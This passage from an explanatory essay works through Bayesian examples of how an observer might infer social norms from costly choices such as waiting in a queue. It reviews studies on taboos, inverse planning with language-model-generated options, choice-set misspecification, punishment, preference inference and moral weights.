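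The theory also aims to explain how costly customs spread. *Explaining costly religious practices* (Brusse, Handfield and Zollman, 2022) uses the example of a church collection. Churchgoers who see others give money willingly conclude that the givers really believe God rewards the pious. This makes them more likely to believe it too, and once they do, they have their own reason to give.

The reasoning is the same as in the queue. An action that requires a sacrifice is much more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, so it shifts the odds. But Henrich's hypothesis is about what one person sincerely believes, and that person has usually stated the belief. At the ice-cream stand nobody has said anything, and the observer wants to know what a whole community does and demands. Henrich's theory therefore directly supports only the narrower claim that if a local tells a newcomer that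 people queue here, and then waits in line when she could easily have pushed in, the newcomer has more reason to believe her. To infer an unspoken norm, the observer must also treat the norm as a shared cause of many people's actions, as Tan and Ong modelled.

Singh and Henrich's own experiment comes closer to norms. They worked among the Mentawai of Siberut Island in Indonesia, whose shamans live under many taboos. They described two imaginary shamans to 96 villagers and analysed the answers of the 68 who passed their checks. Both shamans followed all the usual taboos. One also didn't eat certain prized game animals or, in another version, never slept with his wife. The other merely disliked chili and liked cassava leaves.

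When the researchers asked which of the two believed more strongly in the Mentawai religion, villagers chose the self-denying shaman with a probability of 0.92. They also tended to infer from this one choice of his that he was more cooperative (0.88), more powerful (0.84) and more unlike ordinary people (0.78).

Singh and Henrich did not ask villagers whether a rule forbade him the game or the sex. Yet many called him *makeikei*, or tabooed, without prompting, although shamans don't normally have to give up the animals he avoided. This is probably the closest the study comes to showing people inferring a prohibition from a forgone benefit. It is suggestive at best, because Singh and Henrich don't report how many people said it, and people who already know that shamans have many taboos would need very little evidence to suspect another.

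Their survey of real taboos also found a norm that nobody could learn this way. Shamans in all four regions they studied must never eat eel or flounder. Giving up eel is a real sacrifice, since villagers named it more often than any other river animal except shrimp when asked what they liked and ate most. But people in the interior never come across flounders, and several told the researchers they had never eaten one. A shaman who lives there gives up nothing by avoiding flounder, so his neighbours can learn of the taboo only by being told.

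## How does an observer know what else the person could have done?

The queue calculation assumed that each customer could have walked straight up to the counter, but the observer doesn't know whether a rope blocks the front of the stand.

Suppose she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the way to the counter is clear, and everything else stays the same. If a rope blocks the way, everyone waits, whether or not there is a norm. The probability that a customer waits becomes:

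without a norm: 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.56

with a norm: 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.94

The likelihood ratio falls from 7.4 to 1.7, so seeing one person wait raises the probability of a norm from 0.20 to 0.30 instead of 0.65.

Watching more customers wait doesn't help, because a rope would stop all of them. After three people wait, the probability of a norm is still 0.30. After twenty, it is back down to 0.21. Even with a norm, about one customer in eight would push in, so a long run without a violation suggests that customers can't push in. But if a fourth customer walks straight to the counter after three have waited, the probability of a norm rises from 0.30 to 0.93. His behaviour counts against the norm, but it also proves that the other three had a choice.

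### Experiments that supply the options

Most of the experiments described so far avoided this problem by fixing the options in advance. The mazes showed every wall, the candy cards listed each bag the person had passed up, and Bailey could either return the tray or leave it. The computational models received the same information. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* that this skips a step, because people have to work out what the options are before they can reason about a choice.

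Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate buyers' preferences from their purchases. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), they usually handle it by assuming, often without saying so, that everyone chose from all the feasible products. If that assumption is false, the basic argument for inferring preferences from choices fails. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which choices depend entirely on which options people had and reveal nothing about their preferences.

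Assumptions about which options people had can greatly change what an observer infers from their choices. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what share of a market each brand would have if every buyer considered all of them. In one market, a brand's estimated share fell from 29%, the largest, to 10%, the fourth largest, when the analysis treated buyers' options as unknown rather than known.

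### Letting a language model propose the options

Chen and her co-authors studied everyday situations in which nobody has listed the options. In their stories, two people have the chance to share something. A pair at a food truck, for example, can leave without a burrito, or buy one and either fetch a knife to cut it in half or take turns biting it. Taking turns suggests that they have a close relationship, but it is much weaker evidence if the truck was about to shut or they had money for only one burrito, because sharing may then have been the only way for both to eat.

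Their method combines a language model with a probabilistic model. The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads the story, what the pair did and the question the observer has to answer, then lists other things the pair could have done, typically two to four. In separate queries, it scores every action for how fully it gets the pair what they want, how much effort it takes, and how much "risk" it involves, meaning how far it exposes one person to the other through saliva, touch or private information. The probabilistic model uses these options and scores to make the inference, applying noisy-rational choice and Bayes' rule as in the earlier examples. Because a language model can produce a different list each time, the researchers repeated the listing 20 times for each version of each story.

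The new element in the probabilistic model is a social cost beside the physical one. For an action a:

cost(a) = effort(a, given the physical surroundings) + discomfort(a, given the relationship)

discomfort(a) = risk(a) × (1 − I)^γ

Here, I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 (completely formal) to 1 (completely intimate), and γ controls how discomfort falls as intimacy rises. If γ is 1, biting from the same burrito is nine times as uncomfortable for new acquaintances with an intimacy of 0.1 as for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. The utility of an action is the pair's desire for the thing multiplied by how fully the action provides it, minus both costs, with weights that the researchers fitted to people's answers.

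The researchers ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 people in the United States. Participants rated their beliefs before and after learning what the pair did, and the researchers tested whether the model could predict the change. In the table, "effort" means how hard it was to share in the less intimate way, such as by fetching a knife. The correlations compare average ratings with the model's predictions for stories the researchers left out when fitting it.

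| Study | People | Subject | What the story specified | What people inferred | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 481 | Food | Relationship, effort | Desire | 0.992 |
| 1b | 237 | Food | Relationship | Desire, effort | 0.993 |
| 2a | 239 | Food | Desire, effort | Relationship | 0.992 |
| 2b | 120 | Food | Desire | Relationship, effort | 0.988 |
| 3a | 239 | Other sharing | Relationship | Desire, effort | 0.990 |
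| 3b | 238 | Other sharing | Desire | Relationship, effort | 0.982 |

The stories in Study 3 involved things like earbuds, sleeping bags and salary details. The model predicted these ratings nearly as well (0.977) with weights fitted only to the food stories.

Participants treated intimacy, hunger and the lack of a nearby knife as competing explanations for why two people bit from the same burrito. When the two had a formal relationship, participants concluded that they must have wanted the burrito badly or that there was no knife nearby. When participants already knew that the two were very hungry or that the knife was far away, they took the shared bites as weaker evidence of intimacy.

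The researchers compared this model with two simpler ones. The first left out discomfort, as most earlier inverse-planning models do. It could not infer relationships, and its conclusions about desire hardly changed with the relationship. The second kept only discomfort, so it treated risky sharing as a direct sign of closeness. It got the direction of the judgments about closeness right, but not how they depended on hunger or on knives being far away.

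The correlations compare averages, so they make the model look more accurate about individuals than it is. Differences between versions of the stories explained only 24% to 50% of the variation in individual answers. Chen and colleagues had planned to judge the models mainly by the probability they assigned to those individual answers, but later gave priority to the correlations. After seeing where the model went wrong, they added a rule that gives some unchosen actions more weight when the observed action is surprising. Under the original plan, the full model predicted individual answers in Studies 1b and 3a no better than the model without discomfort. The case for including discomfort is strongest in the studies where people had to infer the relationship.

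The researchers also did not check whether participants thought of the same alternatives that the language model generated. All the models in the comparison used the same lists, so the experiments test how people reason from a set of options, and only indirectly whether the set was right.

### From relationships to norms

This model infers relationships, desires and physical obstacles, but not norms. The rule that closeness makes exposure more comfortable is fixed in advance and applies to everybody, and the observer learns only how close a particular pair is.

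To learn a norm, the model would have to treat the social penalty for an action as unknown and the same across a whole community. A single pair who fetch a knife may not be close. But if many obviously devoted couples fetch one, a local rule against biting from the same food becomes a better explanation. The observer would need evidence besides the knife of how close the pairs are.

An agent would also have to learn the risk scores by watching the community. In the experiments, a language model told to answer like a regular adult from the United States produced them, so the model supplied much of what a newcomer would need to learn. Chen and colleagues note that in some cultures people in fairly formal relationships commonly share a dish or reveal their salaries, so the same scores could be badly wrong there.

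Even a correct estimate of discomfort wouldn't be enough to identify a norm, because a norm requires people to demand something of each other. Two colleagues may avoid sharing a burrito because the idea of sharing it disgusts them, although nobody would object if they shared it. The model treats the pair as a single planner and contains no one else who could object.

### When the observer gets the options wrong

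In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot is mistaken about a person's options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that sees both packets and mistakenly assumes she compared them will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

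*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) tries to avoid this mistake with web users. A language model reads a page and sorts what the user could have noticed into main choices, secondary alternatives and irrelevant options. Another step then infers what the user believes.

To find out which mistakes do the most damage, Freedman and her co-authors simulated a person choosing a route across a grid containing lava. The robot saw the route, inferred how much the person minded lava and long journeys, and planned a route of its own. "Regret" is how much worse the robot's route was than the one it would have planned if it had known the person's real options, so negative regret means that the mistake helped.

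| Best route on either list | Robot's list of options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Open to the person and on the robot's list | Too short | 0.04 |
| Open to the person and on the robot's list | Too long | −0.04 |
| Open to the person and on the robot's list | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Too long | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

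When the person could take the best route, mistakes about the other routes were harmless on average. This has a simple proof for cases where the robot's list of her available routes is too short or too long. If she would choose the same route from either list, swapping her real list with the robot's turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one, so the two cancel out if they are equally likely. The mistakes may not cancel out if the robot always errs in the same direction rather than at random.

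The last row contains the severe failures, including one run with a regret of 24.7. In one example, the simulated person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options left out the route she had rejected and included shorter routes with less lava that she couldn't have taken. Her choice was the worst on the list, so the robot concluded that she liked lava and long journeys, when she actually disliked both.

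The same thing can happen at the ice-cream stand. If a rope blocks the way to the counter, a customer can only wait or leave with nothing, and she waits because she wants ice cream. An observer who thinks she could have walked up to the counter, and forgets she could have left, will think she took the worse of two options. If he hasn't thought of norms, he may conclude that she enjoys queueing.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options. This is risky for learning norms, because an imaginary option can make people appear to pass up something better. If the observer is sure that the counter is open when a rope blocks it, seeing three people wait makes her 99% sure of a norm that may not exist. If she instead overlooks an open counter, she learns nothing from the line, and her estimate stays at 20% even if the norm is real.

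Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed mathematically that very mild errors in an observer's assumptions about the link between preferences and behaviour can cause very large errors in what she infers about the preferences. Her list of the person's options is one of those assumptions. As Freedman and colleagues note, she can discover some errors in the list when the person does something she had thought impossible, as the customer does by walking up to the counter.

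### How many options are enough?

A person at the beach could do many things besides wait in line, but the observer mainly needs to consider the few that the person would have found tempting. People would seldom choose unattractive options with or without a norm, so including them barely changes the calculation. For example, if the observer adds an option worth 0, such as looking for ice cream in the next town, seeing one person wait raises the probability of a norm to 0.64 instead of 0.65.

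People may think of these alternatives quite naturally. In *How We Know What Not To Think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research on how people think about actions that nobody has taken, and concluded that by default people consider those that are both likely and generally valuable. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that detailed reasoning about other minds is more plausible if people apply it to only a few options.

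Even a short list of options can mislead the observer if it includes the same action more than once. If a language model describes walking up to the counter in three different ways, and the observer counts them as three options, seeing one person wait raises the probability of a norm to 0.80. This is the same problem as the near-duplicate buses. Chen and colleagues removed repeated descriptions before scoring the actions, but matching the wording misses duplicates that are phrased differently.

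How the observer chooses the list of alternatives also matters. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, points out that when economists estimate preferences from only some of the options people considered, they generally need a correction that depends on how they selected those options. A language model that proposes alternatives after seeing what the person did is also selecting options, and its selection method would be hard to write down.

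### Things people don't do

A reader in a quiet library isn't shouting, but she also isn't juggling or frying an egg. She has no wish to do most of the things she isn't doing, so her not doing them is no evidence that they are prohibited.

Suppose that one reader in 50 would like to say something out loud and stands to gain and lose as much as a customer in the ice-cream queue, while all the others would be silent anyway. The likelihood ratio from one silent reader is then only about 1.016. The observer would need to see about 130 silent readers to get as much evidence as from one person waiting for ice cream.

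Chen and colleagues' model shows another reason why omissions are hard to interpret. If a pair eat a cake, this is direct evidence that they wanted it. But declining to share food exposes nobody to anyone's saliva, so it is equally comfortable at every level of intimacy. It is evidence about the relationship only because sharing would have been more comfortable for close friends than for strangers. To learn from the omission, an observer therefore has to imagine the pair sharing. Participants could do this because each story had already pointed out something the pair might share, whereas an observer in the library has no similar prompt to think of shouting.

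An observer may be especially likely to miss the options that break norms. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) found that adults often treat immoral acts as impossible unless they stop to think. Participants judged whether events such as a mugging or a hat turning into a candy bar could happen. Those who had to answer within 1.5 seconds called as many as half of the immoral acts impossible, compared with a quarter for those who had to wait before answering, according to *Me, steal?* (2017), a Harvard news article about the research.

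The study doesn't show that observers leave immoral acts off their lists, because these people were judging what could happen rather than explaining someone else's choice. If observers do leave them off, a newcomer might have an advantage over a local, since pushing in doesn't yet seem wrong to her. A language model trained on what locals write might leave out the same acts they do. Chen and colleagues asked their model for the actions that people "were realistically choosing between". For a queue, a model might reasonably leave out pushing in because so few people do it. The observer would then have no forgone benefit to reason from, however long the line was.

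## What else could explain the costly choice?

Suppose the observer is right about what the customers can do. Nothing blocks the counter, and the customers know this but wait anyway. They must have a reason for waiting, but it doesn't have to be a norm.

*A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) lists twelve explanations that researchers have given for child marriage. Parents may want to avoid the larger dowry that an older bride requires. They may be trying to protect the girl, or they may underestimate the harm, follow a custom whose purpose everyone has forgotten, or fear what the neighbours will think. Someone who observed only the marriages could not tell which of these reasons the parents had.

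To tell a norm from a rival explanation, the observer has to find a situation in which the two lead people to act differently.

### A taste that everyone shares

One customer's unusual taste for queueing becomes a less likely explanation as other people join the line. But everyone on this beach might like queueing because they enjoy the chat. Suppose the observer gives this shared taste a prior probability of 0.05 and the norm a prior of 0.20. If the taste makes waiting worth 4 more to each customer than walking up, 88% of customers wait, the same share as under the norm.

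| People seen waiting | Norm | Shared taste | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The observer soon rules out "neither", but the norm stays four times as probable as the shared taste however many people she watches. Both explanations make each customer's behavior equally probable (a likelihood ratio of 1), even when the customer walks straight up, so the 4 to 1 ratio comes entirely from what she believed before she reached the beach.

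Adding a second, longer line would help distinguish people who wait because of a norm from people who enjoy waiting. Suppose the extra wait is worth −2 to someone who dislikes waiting and +2 to someone who enjoys it. Of the people who join a line, 73% would choose the shorter one if they are waiting because of a norm, but only 27% would if they enjoy waiting. After three customers choose the shorter line, the odds in favour of the norm are about 80 to 1.

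How people react to a breach is also evidence of whether a norm exists. If bystanders object to half of all queue-jumpers under a norm, but to only one in twenty where people merely like queueing, a single objection raises the odds of a norm from 4:1 to 40:1. If nobody objects, the odds fall to about 2:1. Tan and Ong's participants likewise treated Casey's objection to the abandoned tray as evidence of a norm.

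Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms*, asked people about both norms and desires after showing them the same behaviour. In their third experiment, 32 adults watched groups of five cartoon characters. Four characters in each group moved to a bottom corner of the screen, either in a straight line or by jumping. The participants then rated how likely it was that there was a norm of moving in straight lines, and how likely the fifth character, which had done neither, was to want to move that way.

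| Characters moving in a straight line | Probability of a norm | Probability that the fifth character wanted to |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Ratings of desire varied much less than ratings of the norm, but they did vary, even though the fifth character had given no sign of what it wanted. Participants seem to have thought either that members of a group share tastes or that a norm changes what its followers want.

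Duan and colleagues then compared the three causal models that Tan and Ong had used. The model in which norms and desires influence behaviour separately predicted the norm ratings best. Duan and colleagues call it the independent-effect model, and Tan and Ong called it joint-effect. On a measure of predictive error, the fully connected model was 4.9 points worse and the desire-mediation model was 9.6 points worse. The desire-mediation model did not reliably predict the ratings. Duan and colleagues conclude that people can infer a norm without first inferring desires. They suggest that Tan and Ong's results differed because Tan and Ong's stories showed a single person rather than a group, and because people had already come to want what familiar norms about litter require.

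However, the gap between the two best models is small, and the experiment did not vary how much effort the movement took. A straight line is also the easiest way to reach a corner, so an observer who looked for forgone benefits should have seen little sign of a norm. Participants may mostly have been counting characters. In the two earlier experiments, with 32 people each, a model that only counted characters also predicted the ratings. It failed once the researchers controlled for differences between conditions, but a counting model can predict only those differences.

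### Mistakes, obstacles and habits

A customer may wait because she has misread a sign and thinks the counter serves only people from the line. The observer can ask her, or watch what she does when she learns the truth. If she was waiting only because of the mistake, she will walk up to the counter. This test works even if everyone has misread the same sign.

False beliefs about other people are more complicated, because they can sustain a real norm. Bicchieri and colleagues describe *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most people privately dislike a practice but support it in public because each thinks the others support it. Telling them what the others really think might end the practice. Until then, people follow it and demand it of each other, so it is still a norm.

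Inability is easy to detect when it affects one person. If a man in a wheelchair can't cross the sand to the counter, the observer can watch customers who can. When an obstacle stops everyone, she has to wait until somebody gets past it or it disappears. Parents who have no girls' school nearby, for example, may marry their daughters off early for lack of an alternative. If a school opens and girls start to marry later, the missing school was probably part of the explanation. But this doesn't rule out a norm of early marriage, because the school also increases what parents give up by complying, and people break norms more often when they have to give up more to follow them.

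Habit can also keep people doing something that no longer benefits them. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), 264 adults saw a commuter take the shortest available route home either two or eight times. Then a shortcut opened, and 94% of those who had seen two trips expected the commuter to take it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. When told that the commuter had kept to the old route and asked why, 43% of the first group and 57% of the second mentioned habit or routine.

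People do allow for habit, but probably not enough. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened. An observer who expects everyone to notice the quicker way will look for a reason when someone doesn't take it, and may decide the reason is a norm. Watching newcomers is a useful check, because someone who waits on her first visit can't have formed the habit at this stand. Watching on a quiet morning also helps, because a regular who walks the full length of the zigzag barriers when nobody else is there isn't doing it to avoid pushing in.

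### Kindness, reputation and fear

A woman who lets a tired father go ahead of her may simply feel sorry for him. The observer can test this by watching what she does when someone else would benefit. If she also waits her turn behind noisy teenagers, pity is a poor explanation. People often have several motives at once. In *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, the best models combined a concern for outcomes with a baseline preference that did not depend on them, and the balance between the two differed from person to person.

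She may also want to look considerate, in which case we would expect her to behave differently when she thinks nobody can see her. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* describes an experiment in which people made risky choices in front of an observer whose attitude to risk they had learned. Their choices moved towards what they thought that observer would prefer, rather than simply becoming bolder.

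A private setting therefore tests some explanations better than others. If people still wait when they are alone with an unattended counter, reputation can't be the whole reason, but a shared taste could be. If they stop waiting, a shared taste is unlikely, but a norm is still possible, because they may have been following it out of fear of a scolding. To separate reputation from a norm, the observer needs to change the audience. Someone who wants to impress will adapt to whoever is watching, whereas a norm of the beach stays the same when one local replaces another.

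The customers may instead fear the stand's owner, who has a temper and refuses to serve anyone who annoys him. The agent could test this by coming back on his day off. If customers then crowd the counter and nobody complains, the rule was his and not the community's. People may also defer to someone because that person knows more than they do. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* gives the example of an assistant who follows a senior physician's advice, because of either the physician's power or the physician's greater knowledge.

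### What people learn from punishment

If the owner shouts at a customer who pushes in, is that evidence of a norm or of his temper? Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that observers answer both questions together. In their model, an observer imagines an authority choosing between responses to an act, such as harsh punishment, mild punishment or none, and giving each a utility:

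U(response) = bias × U(target) + a × justice × U(fit) + b × selfishness × U(self)

U(target) is the effect on the person punished, which is more negative for harsher punishments, so an authority with a negative bias finds harshness attractive. U(fit) is highest when the punishment is proportionate to the act's wrongness. U(self) is what the authority gains or loses, and a and b are constants. The authority makes a noisy-rational choice. After seeing the choice, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about the act's wrongness and all three motives at once.

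The researchers tested this with stories about imaginary societies. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". In the first study, which had 358 participants, people rated the act as more wrong when it was punished than when it wasn't. The difference was about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale when the story described the authority as caring about justice, and about 0.7 points when it described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice.

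When participants already knew how wrong the act was, they learned mainly about the authority. They rated an authority who punished a wrong act 2.2 points higher on caring about justice than one who did nothing. When the act was harmless, they rated the punisher about 1.5 points lower than the one who did nothing.

A second study, with 535 people, varied the relationship between the two characters. Participants tended to learn more about the act when an ally punished it than when a competitor did. To see why, suppose a queue-jumper's friend would rebuke him 30% of the time if there were a norm and 1% of the time if there weren't, while his rival would rebuke him 60% of the time with a norm and 30% without one. The friend's rebuke raises the probability of a norm from 0.20 to 0.88, but the rival's raises it only to 0.33.

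The third study, with 361 people, varied whether the authority gained or lost by punishing. This could have shown whether a punisher's sacrifice is evidence of a norm, as a customer's wait is. The authority's gain or loss didn't change people's beliefs about the act, but the stories had already made clear how wrong the act was, so there was little left to learn. It did change their beliefs about the authority, who seemed less selfish when he acted against his own interest.

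Radkani and colleagues fitted the model to the first study and used it unchanged to predict how beliefs would shift in the other two. They compared it with simple regressions that used either the harm to the target alone or both that harm and the authority's own gain or loss.

| Belief about | Correlation, full model | Correlation, better regression |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 |
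| Authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Observers may still disagree after seeing repeated punishment. In a fourth study, participants saw an authority harshly punish daxing on four consecutive days. Those who initially thought daxing was wrong ended up agreeing with those who had been unsure but trusted the authority. Those who initially thought it was harmless remained 2 points away from those who had thought it wrong, and these two groups now also differed by 1.7 points on how much the authority cared about justice.

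All the participants were adults in the United States, and they judged whether an act was wrong, not whether a community demanded that people avoid it. Rebukes from several unconnected people are better evidence of such a demand than any number of rebukes from the owner.

### Asking people

A newcomer could ask people about their reasons. Bicchieri and colleagues recommend separate questions about what people do, what they gain by it, what they think others do, what they personally approve of, and what they think others approve of. The last two are easy to confuse. A woman who would wait even if nobody else cared is following her own moral rule, but if she waits only because she thinks others expect it, she is following a social norm.

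People may not answer truthfully, especially about a practice that is illegal or that the interviewer condemns. One remedy is to have each person secretly toss a coin, say "yes" if it lands tails, and answer honestly if it lands heads. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is an honest answer. But only people who tossed heads can say "no", and they should be about half the group, so if 30% of the group says "no", about 60% would say it if everyone answered honestly.

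Honest people can also be wrong about each other. Bicchieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bicchieri and Chavez gave players $10 to share with a partner. The players could split it equally, keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. Even with a $1 reward for each correct guess, the players estimated that 79% of partners would consider the coin toss fair, but only 52% did.

Even accurate answers don't show which belief causes the behaviour. To find out, Bicchieri and colleagues recommend changing what people expect of others and seeing whether they act differently. If customers stop lining up after learning that nobody here minds pushing in, they were lining up because they believed others demanded it.

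### Telling wants from mistakes

All these tests assume that the observer can infer what people want from what they do. When customers chose the shorter line, she concluded that they dislike waiting. But people who love waiting and reliably pick the wrong line would also choose the shorter one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They describe a person by a *reward*, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. The woman in line may want nothing and have a planner that makes her queue regardless. She may want only to do what she is doing, and be perfectly rational. Or she may want the opposite, and always choose the option she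 wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation does not help. A private setting, a second line and a reaction to a breach only provide more behaviour to observe. Without some assumption about the planner, an agent that tries to give the person what she wants can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible agent.

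Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The three absurd explanations need hardly more code than the behaviour itself. A realistic one, they argue, needs much more, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. Reversing both the wants and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged, and takes only a little extra code.

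The weakest step is the argument that the realistic explanation is longer, which is offered only as a conjecture. Any program that reproduces a person's behaviour must be long, and the shortest one may work by representing her actual wants and weaknesses. Similar reasoning would also cast doubt on physics, since a "law" that just lists every event in history fits the evidence. But this reply doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is only slightly longer than the right one and wrong about everything the person wants.

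This problem is serious for someone learning norms, because she can't conclude that people are giving something up by waiting unless she knows what they really want. But she doesn't need to know that to predict whether they will object if she pushes in.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that an observer must start with assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions", though they have nothing to do with social norms. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's wants and mistakes.

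An alternative is to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the method required an approximate model of planning, and the loss from the approximation outweighed the gain from learning.

Mistakes can reveal a person's preferences to an observer who knows what kind of mistakes to expect. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person steps away from a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her move doesn't show which one she wants. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the reward she likes better.

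People who are still learning are another difficult case. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone gradually get better at pursuing her goals. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Some people in the ice-cream line may also be newcomers, waiting only until they work out what everyone else is doing.

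## How do costs and benefits to other people enter the inference?

The calculations so far include only the customer's own gains and losses. But a customer who pushes in also delays everyone behind her, and Malle and colleagues treat such effects on others as further evidence about norms. An action that benefits other people suggests a prescription, and a rare action that harms them suggests that someone has broken a prohibition.

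Benefits to others affect the inference in two opposite ways. Communities have more reason to demand actions that help people than actions that help nobody, so the observer should start with a higher probability that a norm requires the helpful action. But a person who cares about the others has her own reason to help them, so her behaviour is weaker evidence of a norm.

Suppose six people are in line, and pushing in leaves each of them worse off by 1. If a customer cares about each stranger half as much as about herself, pushing in is worth 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 to her instead of 10. Waiting is worth 6 either way, so by waiting she gives up 1 instead of 4, and the likelihood ratio falls from 7.4 to 2.6. Seeing her wait then raises the probability of a norm from 0.20 to 0.39 instead of 0.65. But if the observer starts at 0.50 because pushing in hurts people, seeing her wait raises the probability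 to 0.72.

A rare harmful act can be a clue to a prohibition, even though the act itself is evidence against one. A man who grabs a stranger's ice cream is evidence that grabbing is allowed, just as a customer who pushes in is evidence against a queueing norm. But his act also shows that grabbing is possible and that somebody finds it worthwhile, so the other people on the beach were probably giving something up by leaving each other's ice cream alone. Their restraint is what suggests that grabbing is prohibited.

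But they may have held back out of concern for the owner. Suppose a stolen cone is worth 4 to the thief and 10 to the owner. If people care nothing for the owner but a prohibition carries a penalty of 8, then with β = 0.5, 12% of them will grab the cone. If there is no prohibition but people care about strangers 0.8 times as much as about themselves, grabbing the cone is worth 4 − 0.8 × 10 = −4, and again 12% will do it. The observer can't tell the two explanations apart by how rare the theft is.

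She needs a case in which grabbing does little harm. If a man has bought two cones and is too full to eat the second, losing it may harm him by only 1. People restrained only by concern for him would now take it 83% of the time, but people restrained only by the prohibition would still take it 12% of the time. So seeing one person leave the spare cone alone favours the prohibition as the explanation by about 5 to 1.

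To reason like this, an agent must estimate how an action affects each person and how much the actor cares about each of them. The effects can be hard to estimate because the people in line aren't making a choice that would reveal how much they mind a delay. The agent has to rely on their reactions or assume that they resemble people whose choices it has seen.

### Caring about some people more than others

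People don't care about everyone equally. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model this with a *recursive* utility, which means that one person's utility includes the utilities of others. For person i:

U(i) = (1 − γ) × R(i) + γ × [sum over every other person j of α(i, j) × R(j)]

R is a person's own welfare, and γ is how much weight i gives to other people as a whole, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The number α(i, j) is how much i cares about j in particular. When γ is 0.5, the formula matches the calculation for the queue with every number halved.

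An observer who had to learn a separate α for every pair of people would need an enormous amount of evidence. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore assume that it depends mostly on a few kinds of relationship:

α(i, j) = φ(i, j) + [sum of the weights i gives to the relationships that i and j have]

The relationships are of five kinds: two people may be relatives, belong to the same group, have helped each other directly, belong to the same wider circle of cooperative people, or just both be people. The term φ covers anything else, such as a personal attachment.

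For example, a woman at the beach has an ice cream that is worth 4 to her and 10 to her hungry brother. The observer thinks she is equally likely to give relatives a weight of 0.8 or 0.1, and knows that her γ is 0.5. Keeping the ice cream has a utility of 0.5 × 4 = 2. Giving it away has a utility of 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 if the weight is high, but only 0.5 if it is low. With β = 0.5, she gives it away 73% of the time if the weight is high and 32% if it is low. Seeing her give it away once raises the probability of the high weight from 0.50 to 0.69, and seeing it three times raises it to 0.92.

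Because the weight applies to relatives in general, the observer has also learned something about how the woman would treat a cousin the observer has never seen. If the cousin is equally hungry, the observer now puts the chance that the woman gives him her ice cream at 70%, up from 53% before seeing her do anything.

The observer can use the same reasoning to learn about a community. In the model, people's weights vary around a group average, and the observer infers each person's weights and the average together. If she sees other people on this beach feed their relatives too, she will expect the same of a local she has just met.

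Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the method in a simulated society of 20 agents divided into two groups. A learner saw between 500 and 2,000 decisions, each a different trade-off between people's welfare. Most were made by the learner's relatives or members of its own group. It quickly worked out those agents' weights but remained very unsure about the other group's. The researchers told the learner who was related to whom and who belonged to which group, so it had to infer only the relationships based on cooperation.

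Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the group average as the group's moral norms. But by Malle and colleagues' definition, a norm also requires people to demand something of each other, and an average of how much people care doesn't include those demands. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues themselves point out that some societies condemn favouring relatives as nepotism, while others consider it a duty. People may love their relatives just as much in a society that condemns favouring them. An observer who watched them feed their brothers and concluded that an official ought to hire his own brother would be wrong, because their society condemns such hiring.

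### Deriving a norm from people's dissatisfaction

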